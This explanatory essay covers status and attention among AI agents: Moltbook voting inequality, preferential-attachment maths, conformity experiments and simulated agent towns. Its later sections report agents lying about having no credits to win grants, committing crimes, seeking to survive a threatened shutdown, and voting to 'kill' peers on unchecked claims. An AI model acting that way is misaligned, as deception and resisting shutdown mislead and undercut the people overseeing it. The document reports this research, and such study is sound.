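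Research on people also suggests why rank might matter less among identical agents. Berger and his co-authors describe an experiment in which white students paid less attention to a partner's race or university when they also learned that the partner was their own age. The similarity apparently weakened the effect of the difference. Agents that know they run on the same model have much more in common than age, so they may give a colleague's title less weight. Telling Barkett's agents that they were identical would be an easy way to test this.

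A rank can also come from another agent. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the title was two or three words in brackets after a colleague's name, and an agent can write such words about itself. On OpenAI's board, the founder's successor labelled its messages as assignments, so every agent that read them saw a claim to authority. Models that yield to titles in a researcher's prompt may well yield to titles that agents give themselves, so one agent's claim could be enough to start a real hierarchy. That would not explain why the successor made its claim, since nobody had told it that it was senior.

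## How attention collects on a few agents on social platforms

Attention tends to go to those who already have it, so an agent can rise above the others without a title or a claim to authority. It also doesn't have to defeat them, as in a pecking order, or make them obey. Network scientists call this tendency of attention to accumulate preferential attachment, meaning that the more votes, links or followers a member of a network has, the more likely it is to get the next one.

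### Two agents and a run of votes

Suppose two identical agents, A and B, start with one vote each, and each new vote goes to an agent with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. Each agent has an even chance of getting the first new vote. If A gets it, A leads 2–1 and has a two-in-three chance of getting the next one. The probability that A gets both new votes is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B is just as likely to get both, which leaves a probability of 1/3 for a 2–2 tie.

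All three scores are equally likely, and so are the possible scores after any number of votes. In the long run, A's share of the votes is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A and B each have a 25% chance of ending with more than 75% of the votes, so there is a 50% chance that one of them does, even though the two agents are identical.

If voters tossed coins instead, the chance that either agent had more than 75 of the first 100 votes would be under one in a million. Under preferential attachment, the effects of early luck also last, because the first few votes change the shares a lot and the thousandth hardly changes them.

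The result depends on how strongly voters favour the leader. If each agent's chance of getting the next vote were proportional to the square of its votes, an agent leading another 2–1 would get it with probability 4/5, and eventually one agent would get every new vote. If an agent's chance rose less than proportionally with its votes, the two agents would drift back toward equal shares.

### Votes on Moltbook

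Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion forum for AI agents that works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment, vote posts up or down and follow one another, while people are only supposed to watch. Approval from other agents adds to an agent's karma, the site's reputation score.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,040 posts from the first 12 days. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything, was 0.992 for upvotes but only 0.601 for posts written. Differences in how much the agents posted therefore explain little of the inequality. Even without the top 1% of accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was 0.786.

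Many of these votes may not reflect choices by agents, though. The most popular post had 886,840 upvotes, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented in the site's first eight months. Even if all of them had upvoted that post once, some 700,000 votes must have come from accounts that never wrote anything, or from repeat voting. The paper also cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, and that nothing stopped people from registering accounts by script. A small number of people could have produced much of the inequality in votes.

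Attention is less concentrated in comments. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped who had replied to whom by February 2 and found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. That is very unequal, but far less so than 97% going to the top 1%.

The inequality formed within days. Price and his co-authors divided agents into four equal groups by the time of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent and the latest averaged 1.9. A few very large totals account for most of that gap, but the earliest group's median was also higher, at 21 upvotes compared with 1.

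Preferential attachment predicts an advantage for early arrivals, but early arrivals also had more time to collect votes. An agent that joined on day ten had only two days, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. The first accounts may also have had more skilled owners, promotion by the site, or less competition. Price and his co-authors therefore call the pattern consistent with preferential attachment and don't claim to have shown the mechanism.

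### Who answers whom

Attention on Moltbook mostly went one way. In Price and colleagues' data, only about 1% of the links from a commenter to a post's author were matched by a link back. This figure understates how much the agents talked to each other, because the data left out replies to comments. If A commented on B's post and B replied there, the exchange still counted as one-way. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which included replies, reports that 12.9% of links were mutual.

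The median account was also active for less than two and a half minutes, and 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, so many had little chance to return anyone's attention. The low reciprocity may therefore be due more to followers that had stopped running than to leaders that ignored them.

Price and his co-authors ranked agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that receive a lot of it themselves. The top two differed in how many agents' posts they commented on. The first, eudaemon_0, received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. Senator_Tommy, in second place, received comments from 288 and commented on posts by only 12.

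Agents with more karma tended to have more followers. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) studied a small sample of 3,050 posts and found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, compared with 0.25 between number of posts and followers. They conclude that agents prefer to follow peers that have proved reliable. But a correlation of 0.43 means that karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in followers. Having more followers could also increase an agent's karma, since more readers might upvote its posts. And karma counts approval, whether or not the post that earned it was reliable.

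### Differences from human networks

De Marzo and colleagues analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts and found that, as on human sites, most got little attention while a few drew enormous discussions. Interest in a post also faded at about the rate researchers had measured on Twitter. A ten-hour-old post received roughly a tenth as many new comments per hour as a one-hour-old post.

Moltbook was less top-heavy than Reddit on two measures. Among large discussions on Reddit, those ten times larger are about 50 to 80 times rarer. On Moltbook, they were roughly 170 times rarer after posts flooded with spam were removed, so giant discussions dominated less. Subscriptions to communities were also less concentrated than on Reddit, excluding the five communities that every new agent joins automatically.

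Moltbook also differed from Reddit in how upvotes grew with comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments tends to have ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. De Marzo and his co-authors tested and ruled out several explanations, including argumentative threads and the poster's standing, but did not find the cause.

Only 0.31% of the agents' votes on Moltbook were downvotes. Price and his co-authors suggest that training models to be agreeable may remove the disagreement that slows the rise of leaders in human groups. That could make an early lead easier to keep on Moltbook than on a human site, though nobody has tested this by making some agents more quarrelsome.

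Hou and Ji found that the best-connected agents on Moltbook interacted mainly with poorly connected ones. In human social networks, well-connected people tend, if anything, to be linked to each other. The most popular agents therefore looked more like separate broadcasters, each with its own audience, than like an elite whose members knew one another.

### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, an older platform, shows which of these features depend on the site. It resembles X, with posts and followers, but all its users are language models. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), a person writes a short description of an agent's identity and interests, and the platform then runs the agent without that person's involvement.

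Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 Chirper agents over about a year in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*. As on Moltbook, a few agents had far more followers than the rest. But Chirper agents followed each other back about as often as people do. Since the agents on both sites run on language models, the one-way attention seen on Moltbook can't be a fixed trait of such agents. The sites may differ partly because the Chirper finding is about follows and the Moltbook finding is about comments, and partly because Chirper runs the agents itself, which gave them time to respond.

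Chirper's agents were also 1.91 times as likely to follow agents that posted about similar things, and the similarity already existed when they made the connection. They can't have chosen by popularity alone, because they would then have followed the same few leaders whatever they themselves posted about.

The network had an unusually large number of agents with between 10 and 25 connections, which is not normal in human networks. This suggests that something in the platform or the models set a typical number of connections, but Hashemi and Macy's data don't show what.

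### Visible counts and attractive names

Observing a live site can't separate the effect of an agent's existing popularity from everything else that might attract others to it. An early experiment separated them using GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) added agents to a simulated social network one by one. Each new agent saw a list of the existing agents in random order, identified by random three-character names, and chose some of them as friends. In some runs, the list also showed how many friends each agent had.

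When friend counts were visible, a handful of agents got almost all the links, a larger share than in any real social network. When the counts were hidden, some agents still became hubs, including ones that had arrived late, even though the links should have spread out evenly.

The agents' names were responsible. GPT-3.5 tended to choose some strings of characters over others, so an agent could become popular because of its name. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the names among the agents before each choice while keeping each agent's friends the same.

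| | Friend counts visible | Friend counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | A handful of agents get nearly all links | Some hubs, unrelated to time of arrival |
| Names shuffled | A few large hubs, as on human networks | Links spread almost at random |

With shuffled names, visible friend counts were enough to produce a network like those of human social media. Agents with ten times as many friends were about a hundred times rarer, and older agents tended to have more friends. An agent's chance of getting a new link rose roughly in proportion to the number of friends it already had. This inequality disappeared when the counts were removed.

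The agents gained nothing by befriending popular ones, so incentives can't explain the result. Imitation of humans can, because the prompt told the model it was a user of an online social network, and human writing contains plenty of evidence that people on such networks follow the popular. But once the names were meaningless, the listed agents differed only in their friend counts, so the model might have chosen based on any number it was shown. A version of the experiment with an irrelevant number beside each name would have helped distinguish these explanations.

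GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may not favor the same names. The problem still matters for any study of leadership among agents, because a ranking that looks like the result of social interaction can instead come from the model's bias toward the leader's name.

### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia later measured how strongly models follow a majority when there is no reason to prefer either option, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents in a group started with one meaningless option and half with another. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it all the others' choices, and asked it to choose again.

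Let *m* be the lead of the first option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

*P* = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers call β the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. At β = 0, an agent ignores the others and picks at random. At β = 1, it picks the first option 60% of the time, which matches that option's share of support. At β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, so a modest lead grows quickly.

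Larger groups need a stronger majority force to become unanimous in a reasonable time. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models the force weakened as the group grew, and agreement became very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached agreement even in groups of 50.

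De Marzo and his co-authors compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people thought to make up the largest informal human groups. This comparison makes the agents look more capable than they are. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people hold groups together through relationships, language and shared goals, while these agents only looked at a list of choices. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and there was no right answer.

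The experiment also produced no leaders. Every agent on the list counted equally and had a random string for a name, so the agents were responding to how many others chose each option, not deferring to particular agents. If they were choosing whom to follow instead of choosing between arbitrary letters, the same conformity could create leaders by concentrating followers on whichever agent happened to get ahead. The more capable models generally kept larger groups in agreement, so today's models might concentrate followers more strongly than those in the study, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

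### What people built into the platforms

Moltbook's design may well explain why attention collects on a few agents there. People copied its upvotes, karma and ranked feed from Reddit, where these features already made some users far more visible than others. When the feed sorts posts by score, an agent that reads only the first few will comment on popular posts even if it ignores the scores. This would look like preferential attachment in the data, even though it resulted from the feed's ranking rather than the agent's preference for popular posts.

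The default communities had a similar effect. Every new agent automatically joins five of them, and one, "general", contained 70% of the English-language posts in Li and colleagues' analysis. This is not evidence that the agents especially valued general discussion.

People write the agents' instructions, and some use the agents to seek attention. Price and his co-authors found 413 posts with the same title, which began "Help my dream come true". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* quotes an agent asking for upvotes so that its human could find a girlfriend. Hou and Ji acknowledge that human prompts and the platform's features may account for some of the patterns they found, and describe Moltbook as a hybrid of human and AI activity.

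The 2023 experiment is the best evidence that attention can concentrate without human account owners, a ranked feed or default communities. It had none of these, and showing a number beside each name was enough to produce hubs. Attention can therefore concentrate on a site that shares few of Reddit's features. Agents could probably get the same information without an official score, for instance by noticing whose messages attract replies.

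But design still explains part of the result, since people had to decide to display the number, and the hubs of the shuffled network vanished when they hid it. Concentrated attention seems to require both visible popularity, which the people who build a platform control, and a tendency to follow it, which the models bring. On Moltbook, the ranked feed and the mass registration of accounts probably increased the concentration a good deal, which would help explain why votes there were so much more concentrated than comments.

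### Whether attention amounts to status

A status hierarchy requires unequal deference, agreement about who ranks where, and a ranking that persists. An agent can collect thousands of upvotes without any of these. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs of all three in Moltbook's first 12 days in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*.

To see whether agents influenced one another, researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts resembled the other agent's post no more than the earlier ones did, and the same was true when they were compared with a random post from the same day. Agents also didn't shift toward the kind of post that had earned them the most votes, so the group's approval seems to have had little effect on what they wrote next.

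This counts against popular agents having shaped the others, but it is an indirect test of deference. An agent could install a tool because a well-known agent recommended it, or drop a plan because that agent objected, without changing the subjects it posts about.

On Chirper, by contrast, Hashemi and Macy found that connected agents grew more alike the longer they stayed connected, with similarity rising about sixfold over a year. This held even for agents that started without any description from a person. Twelve days on Moltbook may have been too short for such a change, and Chirper gave every agent a memory of its past posts and actions. But agents can also grow alike because they read the same trending posts, and even if they do influence each other, that wouldn't rank some above others.

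To test whether agents on Moltbook agreed about who mattered, Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts there asking for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Fifteen of these received any comments, five received comments that named a user or post, and one received valid references. Even the recommendations on that one post differed, which suggests that the agents had no shared view of who mattered.

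The lack of replies is harder to interpret than the wrong answers. In the same study, 81% of all Moltbook posts had at least one comment, compared with a third of the questions the researchers posted. The questions may have gone unanswered because few agents saw them or because nothing in the agents' instructions prompted a reply. An agent may also follow the most popular accounts whenever it sees their scores but be unable to name them later. Such agents would agree on which accounts to follow, but only while the site displayed the ranking.

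Top agents also don't seem to keep their positions for long. Li, Li and Zhou identified the agents whose PageRank stood well above everyone else's each day, and found that the group kept changing. They also report that the top ten agents' combined share of influence fell sharply after the first few days, but this is less informative because the network grew from 19 agents on its first day to over 23,000 a week later. The top ten in a group of 19 are bound to have a large share.

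The agent eudaemon_0 came first in Price and his co-authors' ranking, in the ranking in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, and in Li, Li and Zhou's count of comments received. But all three totals cover the whole period, so a single very popular early post could have kept eudaemon_0 on top long after other agents had stopped responding to it. The site's decline would also have disturbed any ranking, since the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

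The best evidence for status on Moltbook is what the leading agents did. According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, eudaemon_0 presented itself as a guide to the platform, and second-ranked MoltReg offered tools for using it. The study concludes that agents gained influence by being useful, which would make their influence similar to prestige. But seventh-ranked SelfOrigin received comments or replies from 752 agents and addressed only two, and the study doesn't compare useful agents with equally visible ones that offered nothing. Agents may also have used MoltReg's tools simply because they worked, as with the shared code on OpenAI's message board.

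## Scarcity and mortality in human and AI groups

A top place in Moltbook's rankings gave the agent that held it very little. High-ranking people usually get better food, first choice of land, and a hearing when there is time for only one plan. They also die, and someone has to replace them. Scarcity and death explain much of how human hierarchies are shaped, so agents that faced neither would have less reason to rank themselves, or might do it differently.

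### What scarcity does for rank

Scarcity makes high rank more useful. When a well runs dry by noon, people have reason to fight for first place in the queue and to befriend whoever controls it, whereas they gain little by drinking first if there is enough water for everybody.

Many foraging peoples have had lean seasons and nobody who could give orders, so scarcity doesn't always produce chiefs. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that such equality takes effort. In the small-scale societies he surveyed, ordinary members combined against anyone who tried to dominate them. They criticised and ridiculed him, and if that failed they disobeyed him or moved away. In extreme cases they killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers together dominate anyone who tries to lead them.

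Richard Lee describes a mild version among the !Kung of southern Africa in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969). When he bought a huge ox for a feast, people kept telling him it was a bag of bones. They treated successful hunters the same way. One of them explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat may start to think of himself as a chief, so they belittle his kill. They still ate the meat, and presumably still knew who hunted well, but they didn't let a good hunter use his skill to gain command over others.

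The effect of scarcity also depends on whether anyone can hoard the scarce resource. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), James Woodburn compared foragers who eat their food soon after getting it with peoples who depend on stores and other assets built up over time, and found firm equality among the first group. One family can control a salmon stream or a granary, but it can hardly control a herd of antelope. On the Pacific coast of North America, foragers who stored salmon in bulk had nobles, commoners and slaves.

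Scarcity favours rank when someone can control the supply and the others can't easily band together or leave. AI agents may be less able to resist than foragers because, although an agent can ignore a domineering agent, it usually can't leave the group its operator put it in.

Very severe scarcity can break a ranking. In the hawk-dove game, the lower-ranked contestant yields because it would lose more by fighting back. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 2 and the penalty for losing a fight was 6. If a contestant is close to starving, so that going without the prize means losing a further 5, it loses 5 for certain by yielding but only 4.5 on average by fighting back. It then does better to fight than to accept the bottom place. On this reasoning, rank should be most stable when resources are scarce but going without them isn't deadly.

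### What death does for rank

Limited lifespans create seniority. Older people have had longer to learn and to make allies, and juniors who expect to become senior have a reason to accept lower status. Among the Maasai of East Africa, men of similar age move together from warrior to elder, so a young man who defers to the elders can expect deference when he is older.

Death also leaves positions vacant. A hierarchy that outlasts its leader needs a way to choose a successor, and without one people fight over the position. People hurry to gain rank because they know their time is limited.

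Inheritance determines how much of an advantage outlasts its owner. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009) compared 21 small-scale societies in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*. Herders and farmers passed much of their wealth to their children and were very unequal. Foragers and people who farmed small gardens passed on less wealth and were less unequal.

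Agents that never die could still form a very rigid hierarchy, even without heirs or elders. An immortal leader would keep the accumulated advantages that death without inheritance takes away. In Hickey and Davidsen's model, the same members keep fighting indefinitely, and when status gives a large advantage, one of them ends up with almost all of the status.

### The argument that agents lack both

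An operator can start a thousand copies of a capable agent, so each one is easy to replace. The operator can also pause an agent for a year and restart it from a saved state, and it won't have aged. Agents don't eat or raise children. If they gain nothing by outranking one another and have nobody whose position they could inherit, any hierarchy among them must come from imitation or design.

AI agents can face scarcity even though they can be copied, because each new copy adds to the demand for the resources they share. Suppose 500 copies of an agent write changes to a program and one person can review 20 changes a day. Doubling the number of copies would double the number of changes to review, but the person could still review only 20 a day. Computation, database access and permission to use an account can run short in the same way.

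However, a shortage may affect the owner and not the agent. A company that pays for electricity has a reason to save it, but its agents don't until the company gives them one, for instance by cutting off a run at a fixed budget or by penalising long runs in training. Agents can also face a shortage that their owner doesn't, as when the designer of a simulated town makes them badly need credits that the designer can issue for free.

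Even when agents do face a shortage, they won't compete over it if they all share the same goal. If the 500 copies care only about the finished program, each should want the reviewer to read the most important change first, whoever wrote it. They may still need to coordinate the order of the queue. High rank benefits an individual agent when the agents have separate goals, such as different users to serve or separate scores, and one agent's gain is another's loss.

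### When a run ends

The approaching end of a run can make agents act more urgently, but not always more selfishly. On OpenAI's message board, some agents near the end of their budgets took risks for others.

The end of an AI agent's run destroys less than a human death does. When a skilled potter dies, her hands, memory and plans are lost together. When a run ends, the model remains, and another run can start from it within seconds. The agent's notes may also remain, and if the operator saved its full working text, a new run can resume the task almost where the old one stopped. The nearest equivalent to the end of a family line would be a company deleting all the records and retiring the model.

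Seniority is therefore possible among agents that start at different times, since one that has been running for ten hours may know more about a project than one that began a minute ago. If agents start together with equal budgets, none is senior to the others. Succession matters only if the operator doesn't restore the old leader. Agents can inherit notes, as the founder's successor did on the OpenAI board, but the founder couldn't pass on any unused budget.

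Human parents tend to want their own children to do well, but agents mostly lack a reason to favour an heir. An agent whose task will outlast its run has a reason to help its successor, but any competent successor could continue the task.

### Simulations with hunger and death

Some developers have built scarcity and mortality into simulated societies, but an early simulation, *Project Sid* (2024), mostly left them out. The company Altera put groups of 30 agents in a village in the video game Minecraft. All had the same personality and a shared goal of surviving and building an efficient village. When they could track one another's goals, they took up farming, mining, guarding and other occupations, and mostly kept them. This division of labour did not rank the agents.

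In another of its experiments, Altera appointed the agents that acted somewhat like leaders. It assigned three to argue for or against taxes and a fourth to manage elections. In one run with anti-tax influencers, 25 other agents voted to lower a 20% tax to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from about 20% to 9%. *Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents lacked robust drives such as survival, and that they couldn't show institutions arising from nothing because their models had learned from human knowledge.

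In later projects, agents had to survive to keep taking part. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes agents that forage on a grid, have offspring and leave written notes. The startup Emergence AI built the towns that Fortune described, and ran two sets of them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first set, and *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports on the second, Emergence World 2.

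| | Agents and models | What is scarce | How an agent dies | Assigned roles | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid*, villages | 30, on GPT-4o | Minecraft materials | Ordinary game rules | None | Three runs |
| *TerraLingua* | 20 at the start, on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | Energy from food | No energy left, or 100 steps lived | None, but most versions assign personality traits, including dominance | Five runs per version |
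| Akkil and colleagues | Ten per town, on Claude, Grok, Gemini, GPT-5-mini or a mix | Energy, bought with credits | No energy left, or a 70% vote | Ten | Several runs, figures from one |
| Barkley | Seven towns, on models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Energy | No energy left, or a vote | Yes | One 16-day trial |

Companies ran or helped run all of these studies, usually with few repetitions. None of the studies compared a society where agents die with an otherwise identical one where they don't, so they can show what agents do under the threat of death, but not how much of that behavior the threat caused.

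### Orders that outlived their authors

TerraLingua's agents come closest to having generations. An agent with enough energy could create an offspring, which inherited its parent's personality with small random changes and started with some energy. Personality and energy could therefore both pass down a family line, although the study doesn't report whether some lines came to outrank others.

Some notes claimed authority over the agents. At step 2,603 of one run, a note ordered all agents to report to a specific square and threatened "decisive action" against any that refused. About sixty steps later, another declared the agents free to pursue their own goals, and several more manifestos followed. At step 2,790, a new note threatened to destroy unauthorised collaborations.

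No agent could live longer than 100 steps, so the agent that wrote the last order in the dispute wasn't alive when the first one appeared. Written notes allowed the dispute to continue after the agents that began it had died, since each agent's own memory was only a few lines long.

The manifestos resemble the resistance that Boehm described. But a note that demands obedience is only a claim to authority, and these examples don't show how many agents reported to the square. The language of the manifestos also sounds like human politics, as expected from a model trained on human writing. And the designers had added the dominance trait on purpose, to counter the cooperative habits of commercial models, so an agent that scored high on it had been partly told how to behave.

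### More food and more dominance

Of the eight versions of TerraLingua, the one with abundant food had the most displays of dominance, the most aggression and the most fights over territory. One agent took 20 units of energy from another and announced that it was continuing to assert dominance in the area. If scarcity is what makes high rank useful, plentiful food should have reduced the competition for it.

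The abundant version also gave agents a record of the last 20 steps instead of one, so it differed from the main version in two ways. A fairer comparison is with a version that had the longer record but scarce food. Dominance was less common in the abundant version than in that one too, which suggests that the longer record wasn't the whole cause.

*TerraLingua* suggests that agents with enough to eat could defend an area, whereas hungry ones needed each other. This is plausible and fits the idea that desperate groups have little use for rank. But agents in the version with abundant food also interacted much more with agents outside their own communities, so they had more occasions for conflict. Their populations lasted only about 420 steps on average, compared with 755 in the version with scarce food and the longer record. The AI model that labelled the behaviour may also have counted an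 agent's boast as dominance even if no other agent yielded.

Scarcity also had mixed effects in *The Energy Society* (2026), and evidently did not simply favor the most capable agents. The study cut the number of jobs available to its agents from 12 to 6 per round. Larger models then stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small models stayed active throughout. When the agents were cooperating, two of the small models did better than they had with 12 jobs. They may have used less energy on deciding because they had fewer jobs to choose from.

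In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could fine one another, redistribute fish or expel a member. When fish were abundant, these powers raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when scarcity was fatal, partly because no rule can feed five agents from a catch that supports fewer. How readily agents sacrificed a peer or themselves depended on a single sentence of framing in the prompt as well as on the shortage.

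Agents may form ranks without a crisis. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) studied how layers of authority grew among 18 agents in a setting with no sudden shortages. The study couldn't fully rule out that the pattern came from the models' training data.

### Towns where agents needed influence

In Emergence World, being admired by its peers could help an agent survive. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and, according to their prompt, would die if it reached zero. To earn credits, they presented their recent achievements every few days, and their peers voted on who deserved a grant.

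Besides making esteem useful, the designers wrote a prompt that gave each agent an "Influence" level to maintain alongside its energy. An agent could maintain its Influence by getting proposals accepted or writing good blog posts, or it could "assert social dominance" by punching, intimidating, kissing or hugging others, although the rules made violence a crime. The prompt also showed each agent roughly how rich every other resident was. One agent, called the resource strategist, had instructions to build loyalty or destabilise rivals.

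If one of these agents had become a leader, that would have been weak evidence about the effect of scarcity, because the prompt already included an instruction to seek influence and suggestions for how to do so. Incentives and design could each explain a leader's rise, but the set-up varies neither, so it cannot separate their effects.

Scarcity gave some agents a reason to appear to be at the bottom of the hierarchy, because they found that looking needy helped them. They told their peers that they had no credits and were about to shut down, although records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the town that ran on Claude, more than in any other town.

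Agents didn't always act to avoid death, either. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal. No town gained a new agent during the 15 days, so death did not lead to succession and there was no younger generation to outrank. In the mixed town, where seven of the ten agents died, the survivors planned a welcome for a new member, but none arrived.

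### The same start and different societies

The most useful result of Emergence World comes from comparing five towns that had the same rules, roles and starting resources, and differed only in which models ran the agents.

| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
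| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI. Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town, but the overall contrast is too large for that discrepancy to matter. Grok's agents all died within about four days, after a great deal of violence. GPT-5-mini's agents broke almost no rules but died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive. Claude's agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals, with 98% of the votes in favour.

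The same incentives therefore led to different outcomes. Resources and rules alone can't explain why the five societies differed, so the models themselves must have made a difference, though the comparison doesn't show how. All of them learned from a great deal of human text, so imitation in general doesn't explain the differences. Their later training may explain them, or simply their competence, since an agent can forget to recharge whatever its attitude to hierarchy.

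The model didn't determine the outcome either. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Of the three Gemini agents in that town, two committed 216 of the 237 offences that Akkil and colleagues counted, and the third committed three. The third had a different role and took fewer actions, but its rate of offending was also far lower. Claude's two agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, though Emergence AI emphasises that they turned to coercion in the mixed town.

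These figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs were similar in character, and they make no causal claims about the models. They used cheaper models, and the companies' best models might behave differently.

These results don't measure status, because Akkil and colleagues didn't record who deferred to whom. A 98% approval rate could reflect deference to the proposers, a habit of agreeing or a run of sensible proposals. The distribution of credits is the closest thing to a ranking. Its Gini coefficient was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 among the mixed town's three survivors. On the usual formula, the coefficient for three agents can't exceed 0.67, so one survivor must have held about nine tenths of the credits, but we don't know whether the other two listened to it.

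Emergence World 2, which began on 29 June 2026 according to HuffPost's *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026), used newer models and added staged crises. *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the agents again had assigned roles and personalities, and that the Grok town again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The researchers falsely told agents that human lawmakers were preparing to shut their world down. Some agents then looked for ways to survive deletion, according to Barkley, and in another scenario agents voted to "kill" a peer based on false claims they hadn't checked. Killing is the most extreme of the sanctions Boehm described, but foragers used it against people who tried to rule them.

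## Reputation when agents can be copied, renamed and described in advance

The agents in Emergence World 2 that voted to kill a peer acted on that peer's reputation, because they relied on claims about it that they hadn't checked. Reputation also supports rank among people. A plumber who fixes a difficult leak gains standing on her street if the neighbours hear about it, remember it and know which plumber it was. If she overcharges one of them, the others hear about that too, and she can't easily escape the bad reputation without moving to another town.

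People put time and effort into their standing for this reason. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes reputation as depending on a group's collective memory, whereas direct dealings depend on what each person remembers. Collective memory lets people know the rank of someone they have never met. The Chicken Coop agents had no such memory, since each could learn about another only by playing against it.

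### Earned records and written reputations

An earned record is what a person has done. A written reputation, such as a job title, a diploma or a letter of introduction, describes a person to others who haven't yet seen them do anything. Among people, the two are usually connected. For example, a surgeon's licence sums up years of exams, and the board that issued it can take it back.

A newly started agent has no past, but an operator can give it a reputation in advance, and a more extreme one than any person has. The operator can write in the prompts of ten agents that an eleventh is the leading expert in the field, before the eleventh has produced any output. All ten get the same description at the same moment, and models tend to defer to such credentials.

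A description of an agent can affect how others treat it even when the description is false. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which contributions to a common pot benefit every player. Researchers told some models that they were playing against another AI agent and told others, sometimes falsely, that they were playing against themselves. The two groups contributed measurably different amounts.

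A written reputation can also survive bad work. If the supposed expert makes a serious mistake and the next run starts with the same prompts and no memory, the other agents will again read that it is an expert, whereas human colleagues would remember the mistake.

However, an operator can write reputations only into the prompts it controls. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, point out that agents using Google's A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, introduce themselves to strangers with cards written by their own side. No one else vouches for what a card says. Written reputation is therefore powerful within one operator's team, where it is a clear case of the design explanation, but much weaker between strangers. Strangers need an earned record, which is harder for agents to have.

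### The chance of being known

An earned record can make it worthwhile to help someone who will never return the favour, because others may see it and help the helper later. This is indirect reciprocity. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a simple condition for it:

*q* > *c*/*b*

Here *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's record, *c* is what the helper loses by helping and *b* is what the recipient gains. Suppose that everyone in a group helps their partners, except those they know to be selfish. A member who helps once and receives help once gains *b* − *c*. A selfish newcomer never helps and gets help only from partners who don't know its record, so it gains *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Helpers gain more than the newcomer if *b* − *c* is greater than *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to the condition *q* > *c*/*b*.

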